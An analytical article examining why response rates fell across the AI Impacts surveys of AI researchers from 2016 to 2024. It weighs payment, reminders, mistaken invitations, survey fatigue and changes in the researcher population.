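Payment raised the 2023 rate, and the short window and the new venues probably lowered it. The reminder counts for 2016 and 2022 are missing, so reminders can't be compared across the surveys. The 17% rate in 2022 and the 15% rate in 2023 therefore come from different procedures. If most 2022 respondents were unpaid, the fair comparison with their 17% might be an unpaid rate of 10% to 12% in 2023, which would make the fall much steeper than the published one. If the comparison covered only NeurIPS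 and ICML authors, the fall might shrink or disappear.

### Where people dropped out

| Stage | People left | Lost since the stage before | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names collected | about 21,800 | | |
| Address found | 20,066 | about 1,700 | 8% |
| Address worked | 18,459 | 1,607 | 8% |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 | 15,189 | 82% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 492 | 15% |
| Reached the end | 2,650 | 128 | 5% |

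Of the 15,681 people with working addresses who did not respond, 97% never opened the survey. Some of them presumably never saw the e-mails, because a message in a spam folder or an abandoned mailbox doesn't bounce. The others decided based on the e-mail or what they already knew about the survey. Mitchell, who did not respond, told Scientific American that she generally ignores e-mails from strangers who ask her to do more work. She also said she suspected that the survey would attract people with less e-mail to answer and people keen to make their voices heard, and so more junior researchers.

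The next loss is much smaller, but the survey's content is a more plausible cause. Many of the 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing may have clicked to see what it was, or meant to come back later. Others may have objected to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many of them took the perspective of people who fear an AI catastrophe, and that some asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. He may not be one of the 492, since he could have read the questions elsewhere.

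In the 2023 wave, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Even if all 492 people who left did so because they thought the risk was smaller than that, including them would lower the share only to about 32%. The 15,189 people who never opened the survey could change it far more.

Nearly everyone who answered a question in 2023 finished the survey, whereas over a quarter of the 2022 respondents stopped early. The $50 payment is an obvious explanation, but AI Impacts also changed the order and flow of the questions between the two waves. Completion rates for the two pilot groups could help separate these explanations, since both groups saw the same questions, but Grace and colleagues do not report those rates.

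Not everyone who finished the survey approved of it. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Scientific American that he regretted taking part because the survey asked people to speculate about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

### Who took part

Grace and colleagues also compared respondents with nonrespondents by seniority, region and employer. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invited person, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, close to the 66% for women. With an overall rate of 15%, these ratios imply response rates of roughly 10% for the highly cited, 13% for people in Asia, and 10% for both women and industry researchers. The January 2024 preprint describes all four ratios as likelihoods relative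 to the average, but the journal version changed the wording for women and industry. The difference in wording amounts to only three or four percentage points in those two ratios.

### The dispute over whether 15% is low

Grace and colleagues write that 15% appears to be "within the typical range for a large expert survey". They rely mainly on a 2003 white paper by Michael Hamilton, who analysed 199 online surveys and found a median response rate of 26%. Rates were lower for longer invitation lists, and about 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people. Their preprint also cites a survey of life scientists that reached 15.7%.

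In the forum thread, lilly rejected this defence, arguing that if expert surveys often get low response rates, that may only show that many of them aren't very useful. A median of 26% is also much higher than 15%, and few of the other surveys are likely to have paid close to $50 per person. Lilly pointed out that the medical journal JAMA asks for response rates above 60% and the BMJ above 65%, and argued that researchers generally start to worry about nonresponse bias below about 70%. On this view, the ESPAI is especially exposed to that bias because people have strong feelings about its subject.

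Hamilton's white paper gives a response rate of 10% for very long lists. That figure describes surveys in general, whereas AI Impacts reached 15% with a large reward and six messages. Without the reward it might have got 10% to 12%, which is still close to Hamilton's figure. So the claim that 15% is typical for a survey of this size holds, but an old industry average can't show that 15% is good enough.

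The medical journals' 60% threshold shows less than lilly suggests. The first ESPAI wave and the GovAI survey also fell far below it, so a reader who applies it has to discard every one of these surveys of AI researchers, including the one with the best response rate. The threshold therefore can't show whether the 2023 wave is worse than the others.

Another commenter replied to lilly that the question is how large the bias could be. The largest differences in participation between groups, such as academics and industry researchers, were about 1.5-fold, and the commenter doubted that opinions about risk could matter much more than that when the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. That is the right question, but the 1.5-fold figure comes from publicly recorded traits, which don't include worry about AI.

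Lilly's alternative was to invite 4,000 people at random and offer each of them $100. If 30% responded, the survey would have 1,200 respondents and cost $120,000, a little less than the real one. For a share of about 40%, the margin of error from chance would grow only from just under 2 points to just under 3, and nonresponse bias could easily be larger than that. The smaller survey would therefore be better value if higher payments raised the response rate. Grace's experience in 2022 suggests that they don't, and lilly doubted that the rate would reach 30%.

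Lilly also complained that the preprint did not give the response rate until around page 20, though it usually goes near the front. The journal version of October 2025 gives it on the sixteenth of 48 pages. The abstract omits it and states that "most groups responded at similar rates", which is generous, since industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents.

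## The 2024 survey, published in 2026: a 10% response rate

AI Impacts ran the fourth wave in December 2024, fourteen months after the third, and invited people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. According to Portfolio, the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, of which it kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

The 2024 invitation list had only 192 fewer addresses than the 2023 list, but the survey received 726 fewer responses. With a list this long, chance moves a 10% response rate by less than half a percentage point, so it can't explain the drop.

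People who started the survey were about as likely to finish it as in 2023. According to a Czech press report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, 1,489 of the 1,580 respondents answered the extinction question. That is 94%, compared with 95% in 2023. The extra losses in 2024 therefore came almost entirely from people who answered no questions.

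The 2024 results took 21 months to appear. For the 2023 wave, Grace posted a summary on AI Impacts' blog on 4 January 2024, ten weeks after the survey closed. The 2024 wave had fewer respondents than the 2023 wave, which had 2,778 according to AI Impacts' website, but the same page calls the 2024 wave "the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time".

### Payment, reminders and timing

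Grace published the FAQ on the survey's method on 31 October 2025, when AI Impacts had the 2024 answers but had not yet released them. She wrote it to prevent misunderstandings of the 2024 results, but nearly all of its figures come from 2023, and it doesn't give the number of reminders sent in 2024.

Grace's figures suggest that AI Impacts also paid respondents $50 in 2024. Rebutting the idea that AI Impacts tilts the survey to please its funders, she writes that it would be weird to pay $100,000 to reduce nonresponse bias and then introduce that bias for a funder's sake. She adds that sending $50 to 2,000 people in many countries is already miserable work. At $50 each, the 2,052 responses of 2024 would have cost $102,600, so her figures fit that survey better than the larger one of 2023. But she uses round numbers and says her post discusses 2023 throughout, so a $50 payment in 2024 is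 likely but not certain. If AI Impacts did offer $50 again, a change in payment can't explain the fall in the response rate from 15% to 10%.

AI Impacts has run each wave at a different time of year. A December survey overlaps with the NeurIPS conference and, in many countries, the end-of-year holidays, so some researchers who would have answered in October may have missed it.

Portfolio gives no explanation from AI Impacts for the lower rate and doesn't compare it with earlier waves. The rate is almost exactly the 10% that Hamilton's white paper gives for very long lists, so it is ordinary for a survey of this size.

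### How people end up on the list by mistake

The 472 people AI Impacts removed made up 23% of all responses. That is a large share for a survey that starts from a list of published authors. Portfolio doesn't explain how the mistakes arose.

The most likely source of error is the search for e-mail addresses. An address printed in an author's paper is unlikely to be wrong, but if the paper doesn't print one, someone has to look elsewhere, and a search for a common name can easily turn up a chemist or a student who has never written a paper on AI. Grace notes in the FAQ that the way addresses were found has varied in many small ways between waves, so the 2024 search may have been more error-prone than the previous one.

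Whether AI Impacts can directly calculate the response rate among real authors depends on how it spotted the mistakes. If it compared respondents' addresses with author records, it could do the same for the 17,822 addresses that produced no response, and then calculate the rate. If it relied on what respondents reported about themselves, such as never having published at any of the six venues, it would not know which of the people who never replied were real authors.

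In 2023, AI Impacts counted 2,778 responses and analysed all of them. The list may have been free of mistakes that year, or the team may have removed mistakes earlier or missed them. If 23% of the 2023 respondents were also on the list by mistake, that would be about 640 people.

### Correcting the 2024 rate

Removing 472 people from the responses without removing anyone from the list would give 1,580 out of 19,874, or 8%. That is too low, because some of the nonrespondents must also have been invited by mistake. The corrected rate depends on how likely the wrongly invited people were to respond, compared with real authors.

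Write *a* for the response rate among real authors, and *k* for how likely a wrongly invited person was to answer relative to a real author, so that *k* = 0.5 means half as likely. The list then contained 1,580 / *a* real authors and 472 / (*k* × *a*) other people. Together they make up the 19,874 addresses, which gives:

*a* = (1,580 + 472 / *k*) / 19,874

Portfolio gives 19,874 as the number of addresses AI Impacts sent invitations to, so that figure probably includes some that bounced, as the 2023 figure of 20,066 did. The last column of the table assumes that 8% bounced, the same share as in 2023.

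| Willingness of wrongly invited people compared with real authors | Share of the list invited by mistake | Rate among real authors if none bounced | Rate among real authors if 8% bounced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as likely to answer | 13% | 9.1% | 9.9% |
| Equally likely | 23% | 10.3% | 11.2% |
| Half as likely | 37% | 12.7% | 13.8% |
| A third as likely | 47% | 15.1% | 16.4% |

If both groups were equally willing to respond, the correction doesn't change the response rate. Removing 23% of both the responses and the list leaves 1,580 responses from about 15,300 real authors, or 10.3%.

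For the response rate to have stayed at 2023's 15%, the list could have included only about 10,500 real authors (1,580 / 0.1505). The other 9,400 addresses, 47% of the list, would have been mistakes, and their owners would have responded at a rate of 5%, a third of the authors' rate. If 8% of the addresses bounced, about 43% of the rest would have had to be mistakes.

People invited by mistake were probably less willing to respond, because someone who doesn't work on AI has little reason to spend 15 minutes answering questions about its future. The $50 was worth as much to them as to AI researchers, though. The response rate among real authors was therefore probably somewhat above 10.3%, and quite possibly 12% or 13%. It is much less plausible that nearly half the addresses were wrong, because many papers print their authors' addresses.

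If both lists had the same problem, the correction must also apply to both years. Suppose 23% of the 2023 responses came from wrongly invited people who were half as willing to respond as real authors. The 2023 rate would then rise from 15% to about 18.5%, and the 2024 rate would rise to 13.8%, assuming the same share of bounces. Both rates rise by the same proportion, so the 2024 rate is still about a quarter lower. Mistakes on the list can explain the fall only if the 2024 list was much worse than the 2023 one.

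Another calculation doesn't depend on the invitation list. It divides the number of real authors in the results by the number of people who published at the six venues, whether or not AI Impacts found their addresses. In 2023 this gave 12.7% (2,778 of about 21,800), or about 9.8% if 23% of those respondents didn't belong. Portfolio's account doesn't give the number of 2023 authors, the target group for the 2024 wave, but it was probably at least 21,800 because the conferences are growing. If so, the 2024 share was 7.2% or less. Even on the most favorable assumptions, the survey therefore covered a smaller share of the field than the year before. Part of that drop came from invitations sent to people with the same names as the intended authors, rather than from authors' unwillingness to respond.

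AI Impacts could settle most of this with little work. If Grace and colleagues looked up a random 400 of the 2024 nonrespondents, as they did with a sample in 2023, and checked whether each had published at the six venues, they would know the share of mistakes to within about 5 points, enough to tell a quarter from a half.

### The twelve people who gave a reason

In 2024, AI Impacts added a link through which people who didn't want to take part could quickly say why. Twelve people used it, roughly one in 1,500 of those who didn't respond. Two of them wrote that they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, namely advocacy for slowing AI progress and attention to "long-term" risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

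Grace concludes that opinions of this kind might keep away about 10% of nonrespondents, though she thinks even that is unlikely. Two out of twelve is 17%, and with so few answers the data are compatible with anything from about 2% to 48%. People with a grievance against the survey also have more reason to click and explain their refusal than people who are merely busy, so the true share may well be lower than 17%. But Grace points out that a plain answer such as "no time" can hide a difference of opinion, because the same person might have found the time if AI worried them more.

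Both objections came from people who think such surveys give too much prominence to slowing AI down or to distant dangers, so their absence would push the reported risk upwards by an amount that depends on how many of them there are. Portfolio reports that 51% of those who answered an extinction question in 2024 put the probability at 10% or more. If every objector would have answered below 10%, and all other nonrespondents would have answered like the respondents, the share for everybody would be about 46% if objectors made up a tenth of the nonrespondents, 43% if they made up 17%, and 29% if they made up 48%. Grace's view that the effect is small holds for her figure of 10%, but it rests on twelve answers.

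Four respondents to the 2024 survey mentioned Katja Grace by name in their written comments, and two of those said they were familiar with her. Grace treats this as a sign that few respondents recognise who is running the survey. But most people who recognise a name don't mention it in a comment box, so four is a minimum and the real number could be much higher.

### Researchers at the frontier companies

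AI Impacts suspects that its 2024 sample includes too few researchers from frontier companies. More reminders or a bigger payment wouldn't correct this, because researchers who didn't publish at the six venues were never invited.

This problem adds to the one that Grace and colleagues found in 2023, when industry researchers on the list responded at roughly 10%, compared with 15% overall. The two effects multiply, so if a company's researchers were half as likely as others to publish at the six venues, and two thirds as likely to answer if they did, the company would have only a third of its proper weight in the results.

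Weighting these people properly might make the forecast dates for advanced AI earlier. Portfolio cites the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys a set of experts about AI, as finding that the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. This is weak evidence about what the companies' staff would have told AI Impacts, because executives are not researchers and have a financial stake in fast progress.

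A recent set of interviews reaches some of the missing people but can't represent them as a group. In 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, out of 22 interviews it had recorded. According to SMARTmania, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at no less than 10%. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that those who agreed mostly had something to say and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. It had no list of people to invite, so no response rate can be calculated, and it doesn't claim that the group is representative.

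### Other surveys of AI researchers

The survey closest in size is one that O'Donovan and colleagues published in 2025, which Nature Briefing reported on and Grace compares with her own work in the FAQ. It had about 4,250 respondents, 53% more than the 2023 wave, and a response rate of 4%. This implies that they invited more than 100,000 people, at least five times as many as AI Impacts did.

Grace regards O'Donovan and colleagues' method as worse than hers in most relevant ways. She objects that they apparently reported no effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias, chose whom to survey in a way that outsiders can't check, and excluded about 20% of the completed questionnaires. Grace runs a competing survey, and her last objection could also be made against its fourth wave, from which AI Impacts removed 23% of the responses. Excluding people outside the target group improves a sample,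 so the reason for the exclusions matters more than the share excluded. Grace doesn't give their reasons.

Elsewhere in the FAQ, Grace writes that the two surveys recruited participants in similar ways, and she uses the 4% to argue that her 15% is respectable. The 10% would also look good beside the 4%, but the gap between them doesn't show that AI researchers preferred one survey to the other. A list of more than 100,000 people must reach well beyond the authors at six leading venues, and longer lists usually get lower rates.

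The two surveys also seem to disagree about how much researchers worry, but their questions were very different. Portfolio describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, almost certainly the same one, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. As Portfolio notes, this doesn't refute the ESPAI figures, because a person can think a catastrophe has a 10% chance and still worry more, day to day, about something else. The same researchers could have given both sets of answers.

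Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2024 ESPAI wave, respondents chose the global pace of development that would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a slower pace, 29% the current one and 34% a faster one. The surveys are two years apart, and a researcher could be most optimistic about a slower pace without wanting anyone to impose it. How much of the difference comes from researchers changing their minds also depends on whom each team invited and what share of them answered.

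## Why the response rate fell: fatigue, longer lists, a changed population or changed fieldwork

AI Impacts changed several things about the survey between each wave and the next, so no step isolates a single cause.

| | 2016 to 2022 | 2022 to 2023 | 2023 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published response rate | 21% to 17% | 17% to 15% | 15% to 10% |
| People invited | 1,634 to about 4,271 | About 4,271 to 20,066 | 20,066 to 19,874 |
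| Venues | The same two | Two to six | The same six |
| Payment | $250 for one in ten, to an unclear mix with some offers of $100 | Unclear mix, to $50 for everyone | $50, to probably $50 |
| Reminders | Not recorded, to several | Several, to four | Four, to a number the FAQ doesn't give |
| Season | May and June, to June to August | Summer, to October | October, to December |
| Gap between waves | Six years | 14 months | 14 months |

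Almost everything changed between 2022 and 2023, so it is hard to learn much from comparing those years. Comparing 2023 with 2024 is more useful because the venues, the length of the list and probably the payment stayed the same. The published rate still fell by a third, or by a quarter when counted over all addresses in both years. The known differences are the season, the mistakes on the list, and the fact that AI Impacts had sent some 20,000 of these researchers the same survey 14 months earlier. The number of reminders may also have changed.

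### Longer lists

Longer invitation lists usually get lower response rates, and Hamilton gives a rate of 10% for very long ones. Surveys of AI experts follow a similar pattern. Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, and 31% answered (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey asking experts how severe various harms from AI might be. Of the 826 people whose invitations could be tracked, 163 (20%) completed it.

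| Survey | People invited | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 549 | 31% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 826 | 20% |
| ESPAI 2016 | 1,634 | 21% |
| GovAI 2019, new authors | 2,652 | 17% to 20% |
| ESPAI 2022 | about 4,271 | 17% |
| ESPAI 2024 | 19,874 | 10% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 20,066 | 15% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | over 100,000 | 4% |

Surveys with longer contact lists almost always had lower response rates. AI Impacts writes to each person individually, and recipients can't tell whether 1,600 or 20,000 other people got the same message, so the length of the list can affect the response rate only through something that tends to come with it.

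One candidate is how well the recipients know the sender. Müller and Bostrom sent the same questions to four groups, with up to two reminders, and got very different rates:

| Group | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% |
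| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 29% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 10% |

Three of these lists had about 100 people each, but their response rates ranged from 29% to 65%, so list length can't explain those differences. Müller and Bostrom attribute them to whether people knew who was asking. The conference participants did, because Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, but they assumed that most people in the other two groups had never heard of them. The Greek members also got the request through a mailing list instead of a personal e-mail, which may have lowered their rate further.

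Losing personal connections to the people surveyed probably explains little of the fall in ESPAI response rates. A short list is often short because the organisers know the people on it, which isn't possible with a list of 20,000. But the 2016 team presumably didn't know most of the 1,634 authors it contacted either.

Bulk sending may also have lowered the response rate. Grace sent some of the 2022 invitations in small batches, but in 2023 AI Impacts sent about 18,000 in one day. Mail providers tend to treat thousands of near-identical messages from one sender as possible spam. If spam filters caught more of the invitations in 2023, the rate would have fallen even if researchers were just as willing to answer.

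Longer lists also leave less time to check each person's address. A team can check 1,600 addresses by hand, but it has to use quicker methods for 20,000, and some invitations will go to dead mailboxes or to other people with the same name.

If list length mattered through any of these routes, each doubling of the list should have lowered the response rate by roughly the same number of points. Between 2016 and 2022 the list grew 2.6-fold and the rate fell 4.3 points, or about 3 points per doubling. Between 2022 and 2023 the list grew 4.7-fold and the rate fell 2.2 points, or about 1 point per doubling. The $50 payment may have offset part of the second drop, so list length could still have contributed to both.

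A longer list can't have caused the fall from 2023 to 2024, because the list got 1% shorter. By Hamilton's figure, a 10% response rate looks normal for a list of this length, but it would have looked normal in 2023 too.

### Fatigue

If survey fatigue caused the decline, people who had been invited to an earlier ESPAI survey should answer less often than they did the first time, and less often than similar people invited for the first time. How far this could lower the overall rate depends on how many people on each list had been invited before.

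Few people on the 2022 list could have been contacted for the 2016 survey. That survey went to 1,634 authors, and the 2022 list was a random half of a much larger group. Even if all 1,634 had published at NeurIPS or ICML again in 2021, only about 817 of them would have been on the 2022 list, making up 19% of it. If none of those 817 had answered and everybody else had answered at the 2016 rate of 21.5%, the overall rate would have been 17.4%, close to the actual 17.3%. Fatigue with the ESPAI could therefore explain the whole fall between 2016 and 2022 only if nobody had left the field and nobody was willing to answer twice. Neither is believable, given that 24% of the 2016 respondents answered a GovAI survey three years later.

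Other surveys could have tired people out, and they became more frequent. Grace and colleagues list six surveys of AI experts from 2016 to 2019, including their own first wave. In 2022 and 2023 there were at least six: two ESPAI waves, the NLP survey, the unnamed survey that shared the 2022 addresses, a forecasting tournament that included AI experts, and a poll of 216 computer science professors. But several of these reached only small groups, or groups that barely overlap with the ESPAI list. A typical NeurIPS author probably received one or two such requests in those two years, a small burden compared with the rest of their email.

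Conferences have also started sending researchers surveys. AAAI, one of the six ESPAI venues, tried out AI-written reviews for its 2026 conference and asked authors and reviewers about them. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), each review had its own questionnaire, so an author whose paper received four reviews could have filled in four. The organisers received 5,834 responses. The survey came after the fourth ESPAI wave and can't have affected it, but the next wave will compete with requests like these.

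The 20% response rate in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is weak evidence against a general refusal to answer surveys about AI, because the team invited experts from its own database and people its colleagues had nominated. Both groups probably cared more about AI risk than a typical ICML author.

AI researchers also ignore paid requests unrelated to an earlier survey. As a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, Vael Gates e-mailed researchers who had submitted papers to major conferences and offered to pay for their time. Like the ESPAI invitation, the message didn't mention AI safety. Gates reports that the response rate was generally very low, which tilted the sample towards friendly people. A low response rate is therefore not a sign of fatigue unless it has fallen among people who received earlier requests.

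AI Impacts added four venues in 2023, which limited how much fatigue could lower the overall response rate. At most 4,271 of the 20,066 people on the new list (21%) had received the 2022 invitation. If the newcomers answered at the 2022 rate of 17.3%, at least 61% of the 2022 list would have had to be on the 2023 list for the overall rate to drop to 15%, even if none of the repeat invitees responded. Fatigue with the ESPAI was therefore at most a small part of the fall.

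By December 2024, everyone on the 2023 list had already received an invitation, 14 months earlier, and most had received six e-mails in two weeks. Anyone who published at one of the six venues in both 2022 and 2023 now got the whole sequence again, and some had also been on the 2022 list. If researchers were tiring of this survey, the response rate should have dropped slightly in 2023 and sharply in 2024, which is what happened.

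Whether fatigue is enough to explain the size of the 2024 drop depends on the overlap between the two lists. Write *o* for the share of the 2024 list that was also on the 2023 list. If newcomers answered at the 2023 rate of 13.8% (counted over all addresses), the rate *x* among repeat invitees must satisfy:

10.3% = (1 − *o*) × 13.8% + *o* × *x*

| Share of the 2024 list also invited in 2023 | Rate among repeat invitees needed to explain the fall |
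|---|---|
| 25% | Impossible, even if none of them answered |
| 30% | 2.1% |
| 40% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 6.8% |
| 60% | 8.0% |
| 75% | 9.2% |

Many researchers publish at these venues year after year, but many students publish there only once, so an overlap of between a third and a half would not be surprising. The repeat invitees would then have had to answer at a rate of between 3% and 7%, half their 2023 rate or less, which is a steep drop in just over a year. GovAI saw the opposite pattern, with the people it wrote to again answering slightly more often than the newcomers. But everyone in that group had answered the first survey, and more than three years had passed. Most people whom AI Impacts wrote to again in 2024 had not answered the first time.

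People who ignored six e-mails in 2023 are likely to ignore the next six, but their silence doesn't lower the overall rate, because they were already nonrespondents in 2023. Repeated invitations lower the rate only by making people who might otherwise have answered less willing to do so. Having taken part before can also make people more willing, because anyone who received $50 in 2023 knows that the offer is genuine.

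Fatigue probably explains little of the fall before 2023, but it could well explain some of the fall in 2024. It could explain all of the 2024 fall only if many of the people invited had also been invited to the previous survey and fatigue made them much less likely to respond.

### A changed population

The researchers who publish at NeurIPS and ICML in the 2020s are mostly different from those who published there in 2015. The two conferences had about five times as many authors in 2021 as the 2016 team had contacted, so at least four in five of the 2021 authors had not been on the 2016 list. The increase implies growth of roughly 32% a year, though the true rate could be somewhat slower because the 2016 list may have been less complete.

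If the newer arrivals belong to groups that answer surveys less often, the response rate falls even if nobody becomes less willing to respond. Region is the only trait that can be roughly compared across the surveys. In 2016, about 33% of the people on the list had taken their first degree in Asia. In 2023, among the 1,609 people who answered the question on the date of HLMI and for whom it was known where they took their first degree, 624 (39%) had taken it in Asia. Since people educated in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invited person, they probably made up about 46% of the whole 2023 list.

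So the list changed considerably, but the effect on the response rate is small. If people educated in Asia make up 46% of a list and respond at 84% of the average rate, everybody else must respond at about 114% of it. Asian-educated researchers are then about 74% as likely to respond as the others. Take a list on which they make up 30% and the overall rate is 16%. The two groups' rates work out at 12.8% and 17.4%:

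0.30 × 12.8% + 0.70 × 17.4% = 16.0%

Now raise their share to 50% and leave both groups' behaviour unchanged:

0.50 × 12.8% + 0.50 × 17.4% = 15.1%

A 20-point rise in the share of the list who studied in Asia lowers the response rate by only about one point. If everyone on the list had studied in Asia, the rate would still be 12.8%, above the 2024 figure. The actual rise between 2016 and 2023, from about 33% to about 46%, would have lowered the rate by little more than half a point.

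The same limit applies to a change in employers. Industry researchers responded at roughly 10% in 2023, about the same as the overall rate in 2024. A shift toward industry could therefore explain the 2024 fall only if the list had become almost entirely industry researchers within a year. If anything, the list probably shifted away from industry, since AI Impacts thinks the frontier companies now publish less at these venues.

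A drop in average seniority should have pushed the response rate up. People with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely as average to respond, and a field that grows fivefold in six years gains many people who haven't had time to collect that many. If the highly cited share of the list dropped from 30% to 20%, an overall response rate of 15% would rise by about 0.7 points, which would cancel most of the effect of a much larger shift towards Asia.

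The new venues in 2023 changed the population more abruptly than growth did. Grace and colleagues report that 58% of the 2023 respondents, or about 1,610 people, had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Whether these researchers answered less often than their predecessors in 2022 depends on how many of them were on the list:

| NeurIPS and ICML authors on the 2023 list | Their response rate | Response rate of everyone else |
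|---|---|---|
| 8,500 (no growth since 2021) | 19.0% | 10.1% |
| 9,300 (9% growth) | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| 11,200 (32% growth) | 14.4% | 13.2% |

If the two conferences had stopped growing, their authors would have become more willing to answer, and the new venues would explain the entire fall from 17% to 15%. If the conferences had grown by 9%, their response rate would be the same as in 2022. If they had kept growing at the earlier pace of 32%, their rate would have fallen by nearly 3 points, and adding the new venues would have lowered the overall rate by only another half a point. The conferences were growing quickly in these years, so the third row, with 32% growth, is probably closest to the truth. AI Impacts could replace these assumptions with the real number, since it knows where each person on its list published.

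The new venues can't have contributed to the 2024 fall, because AI Impacts used the same six as in 2023. The traits that Grace and colleagues looked up can't explain it either, because the make-up of the field would have had to change enormously in one year. A trait they couldn't look up may have changed. Most of the papers from 2023 came out after ChatGPT had made AI a crowded field, and the people who joined then may be less interested in answering strangers' questions.

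The 2024 list may also have included more people invited by mistake, but this could explain the fall only if the list was much worse than the 2023 one. Its size gives some reason to suspect that it was somewhat worse. In 2023 AI Impacts found addresses for 92% of about 21,800 names. If the number of names had grown by even 10%, the 19,874 addresses on the 2024 list would have covered only 83% of them. A search that finds a smaller share of the right addresses may well turn up more wrong ones too.

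### Changed fieldwork

Fieldwork is everything the surveyor does between drawing up the list and closing the survey, such as sending reminders, making payments and choosing dates. Reminders seem to have had the largest recorded effect, since the 2022 rate rose by eight or nine points while Grace was sending them. The rate fell by about eleven points from 2016 to 2024, so a difference in the number of reminders could produce most of that decline.

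Reminders bring in fewer people each time, so it matters which ones a surveyor leaves out. As a rough model, suppose that each reminder brings in half as many people as the message before it. An invitation that gets 8.5% would then reach 16.5% after four reminders, close to what happened in 2022. Applied to the 2023 wave, which reached 15% after four reminders, the model gives:

| Reminders sent | Response rate in 2023 |
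|---|---|
| None | 7.8% |
| One | 11.7% |
| Two | 13.6% |
| Three | 14.6% |
| Four | 15.1% |

Leaving out the last reminder would have lowered the response rate by half a point, but sending only one would have cut it to 11.7%, close to the 2024 rate over working addresses. The model is based on two numbers from 2022, and that year's trials were messy, so the individual rows are rough. Still, if AI Impacts sent a single reminder in 2024, that would explain nearly the whole fall, and if it sent four again, reminders would explain none of it. AI Impacts writes in its FAQ that the surveys in general relied on "payments, a pre-announcement, and many reminders", which makes a single reminder in 2024 unlikely. Three or four seems more likely, in which case reminders account for half a point at most.

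Payment makes the earlier years harder to compare. If AI Impacts paid few people in 2022, the fair comparison is between rates without payment. Applying the 2023 scaling to 2024 gives a rate of roughly 8% to 9%.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rate | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Approximate rate without payment, if few people in 2022 were paid | 17% | 10% to 12% | 8% to 9% |

On this reading, the underlying response rate fell sharply in 2023, when AI Impacts invited researchers from new venues, sent the invitations in bulk and gave people less time to answer. Paying respondents kept most of that fall from showing in the observed rate. The 2024 fall would then be a smaller, later part of the same decline, and fatigue with the ESPAI would matter less, because few people had received an earlier invitation by 2023.

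If AI Impacts did offer most people $100 in 2022, none of this follows. The published rates would be roughly comparable, and the steep drop would have come in 2024. AI Impacts could settle this from its payment records.

The same uncertainty applies to the four-point fall from 2016 to 2022. Payment could explain some of it if the 2022 respondents received less than the 2016 average of $25, but without any record of reminders in 2016, it is impossible to say more. Fatigue and a changed population explain little of the fall, and a longer list could only have contributed indirectly, so the main remaining candidates are differences in fieldwork and a general decline in patience with e-mail.

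The December timing may also have lowered the 2024 response rate. To account for the fall from 13.8% to 10.3%, it would have had to keep a quarter of would-be respondents from answering for as long as the survey was open. That is conceivable if the survey was open for nine days, as in 2023, because one conference trip or early holiday could cover the whole period. It seems unlikely if the survey was open for several weeks with reminders, because most researchers who were away at first would probably have returned before it closed.

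### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

AI Impacts has both the 2023 and the 2024 lists, and the most useful comparison would divide the 2024 list into people who were also on the 2023 list and people who weren't. Their response rates in the two years would point to different causes:

- If repeat invitees answered far less often in 2024 than the same people had in 2023, and newcomers answered at about the 2023 rate, fatigue is the main cause.
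- If both groups answered less often by about the same proportion, the cause is something that affected everybody, such as fewer reminders, the December dates or a general loss of patience with surveys.
- If repeat invitees answered as often as before and newcomers much less often, the population has changed, or the new addresses were worse.

Repeat invitees are probably more senior than newcomers, and senior researchers respond less often, so comparing the two groups in 2024 would exaggerate fatigue. Following the repeat invitees from one year to the next avoids this bias. If the lists overlapped by half, each group would have about 10,000 people, enough to detect a difference of one percentage point in response rate.

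The random split of the 2021 authors between the ESPAI and the unnamed survey is an even better test, although AI Impacts didn't intend it as one. Many authors in both halves published at one of the six venues in 2022, so they received the 2023 invitation. The halves differed systematically only in which survey they had been assigned to the year before. If earlier ESPAI invitations put people off, the half assigned to the ESPAI should have responded less often in 2023.

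If half of the 8,500 authors published again in 2022, there would be about 2,100 people in each group, and a gap of about 2.2 points would be enough to rule out chance. Fatigue large enough to explain the 2024 fall would be easy to see. With an overlap of 50%, for example, it would produce a gap of about seven points between people with and without an earlier invitation. A gap of zero would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that surveys don't tire people out or that the other survey tired them just as much.

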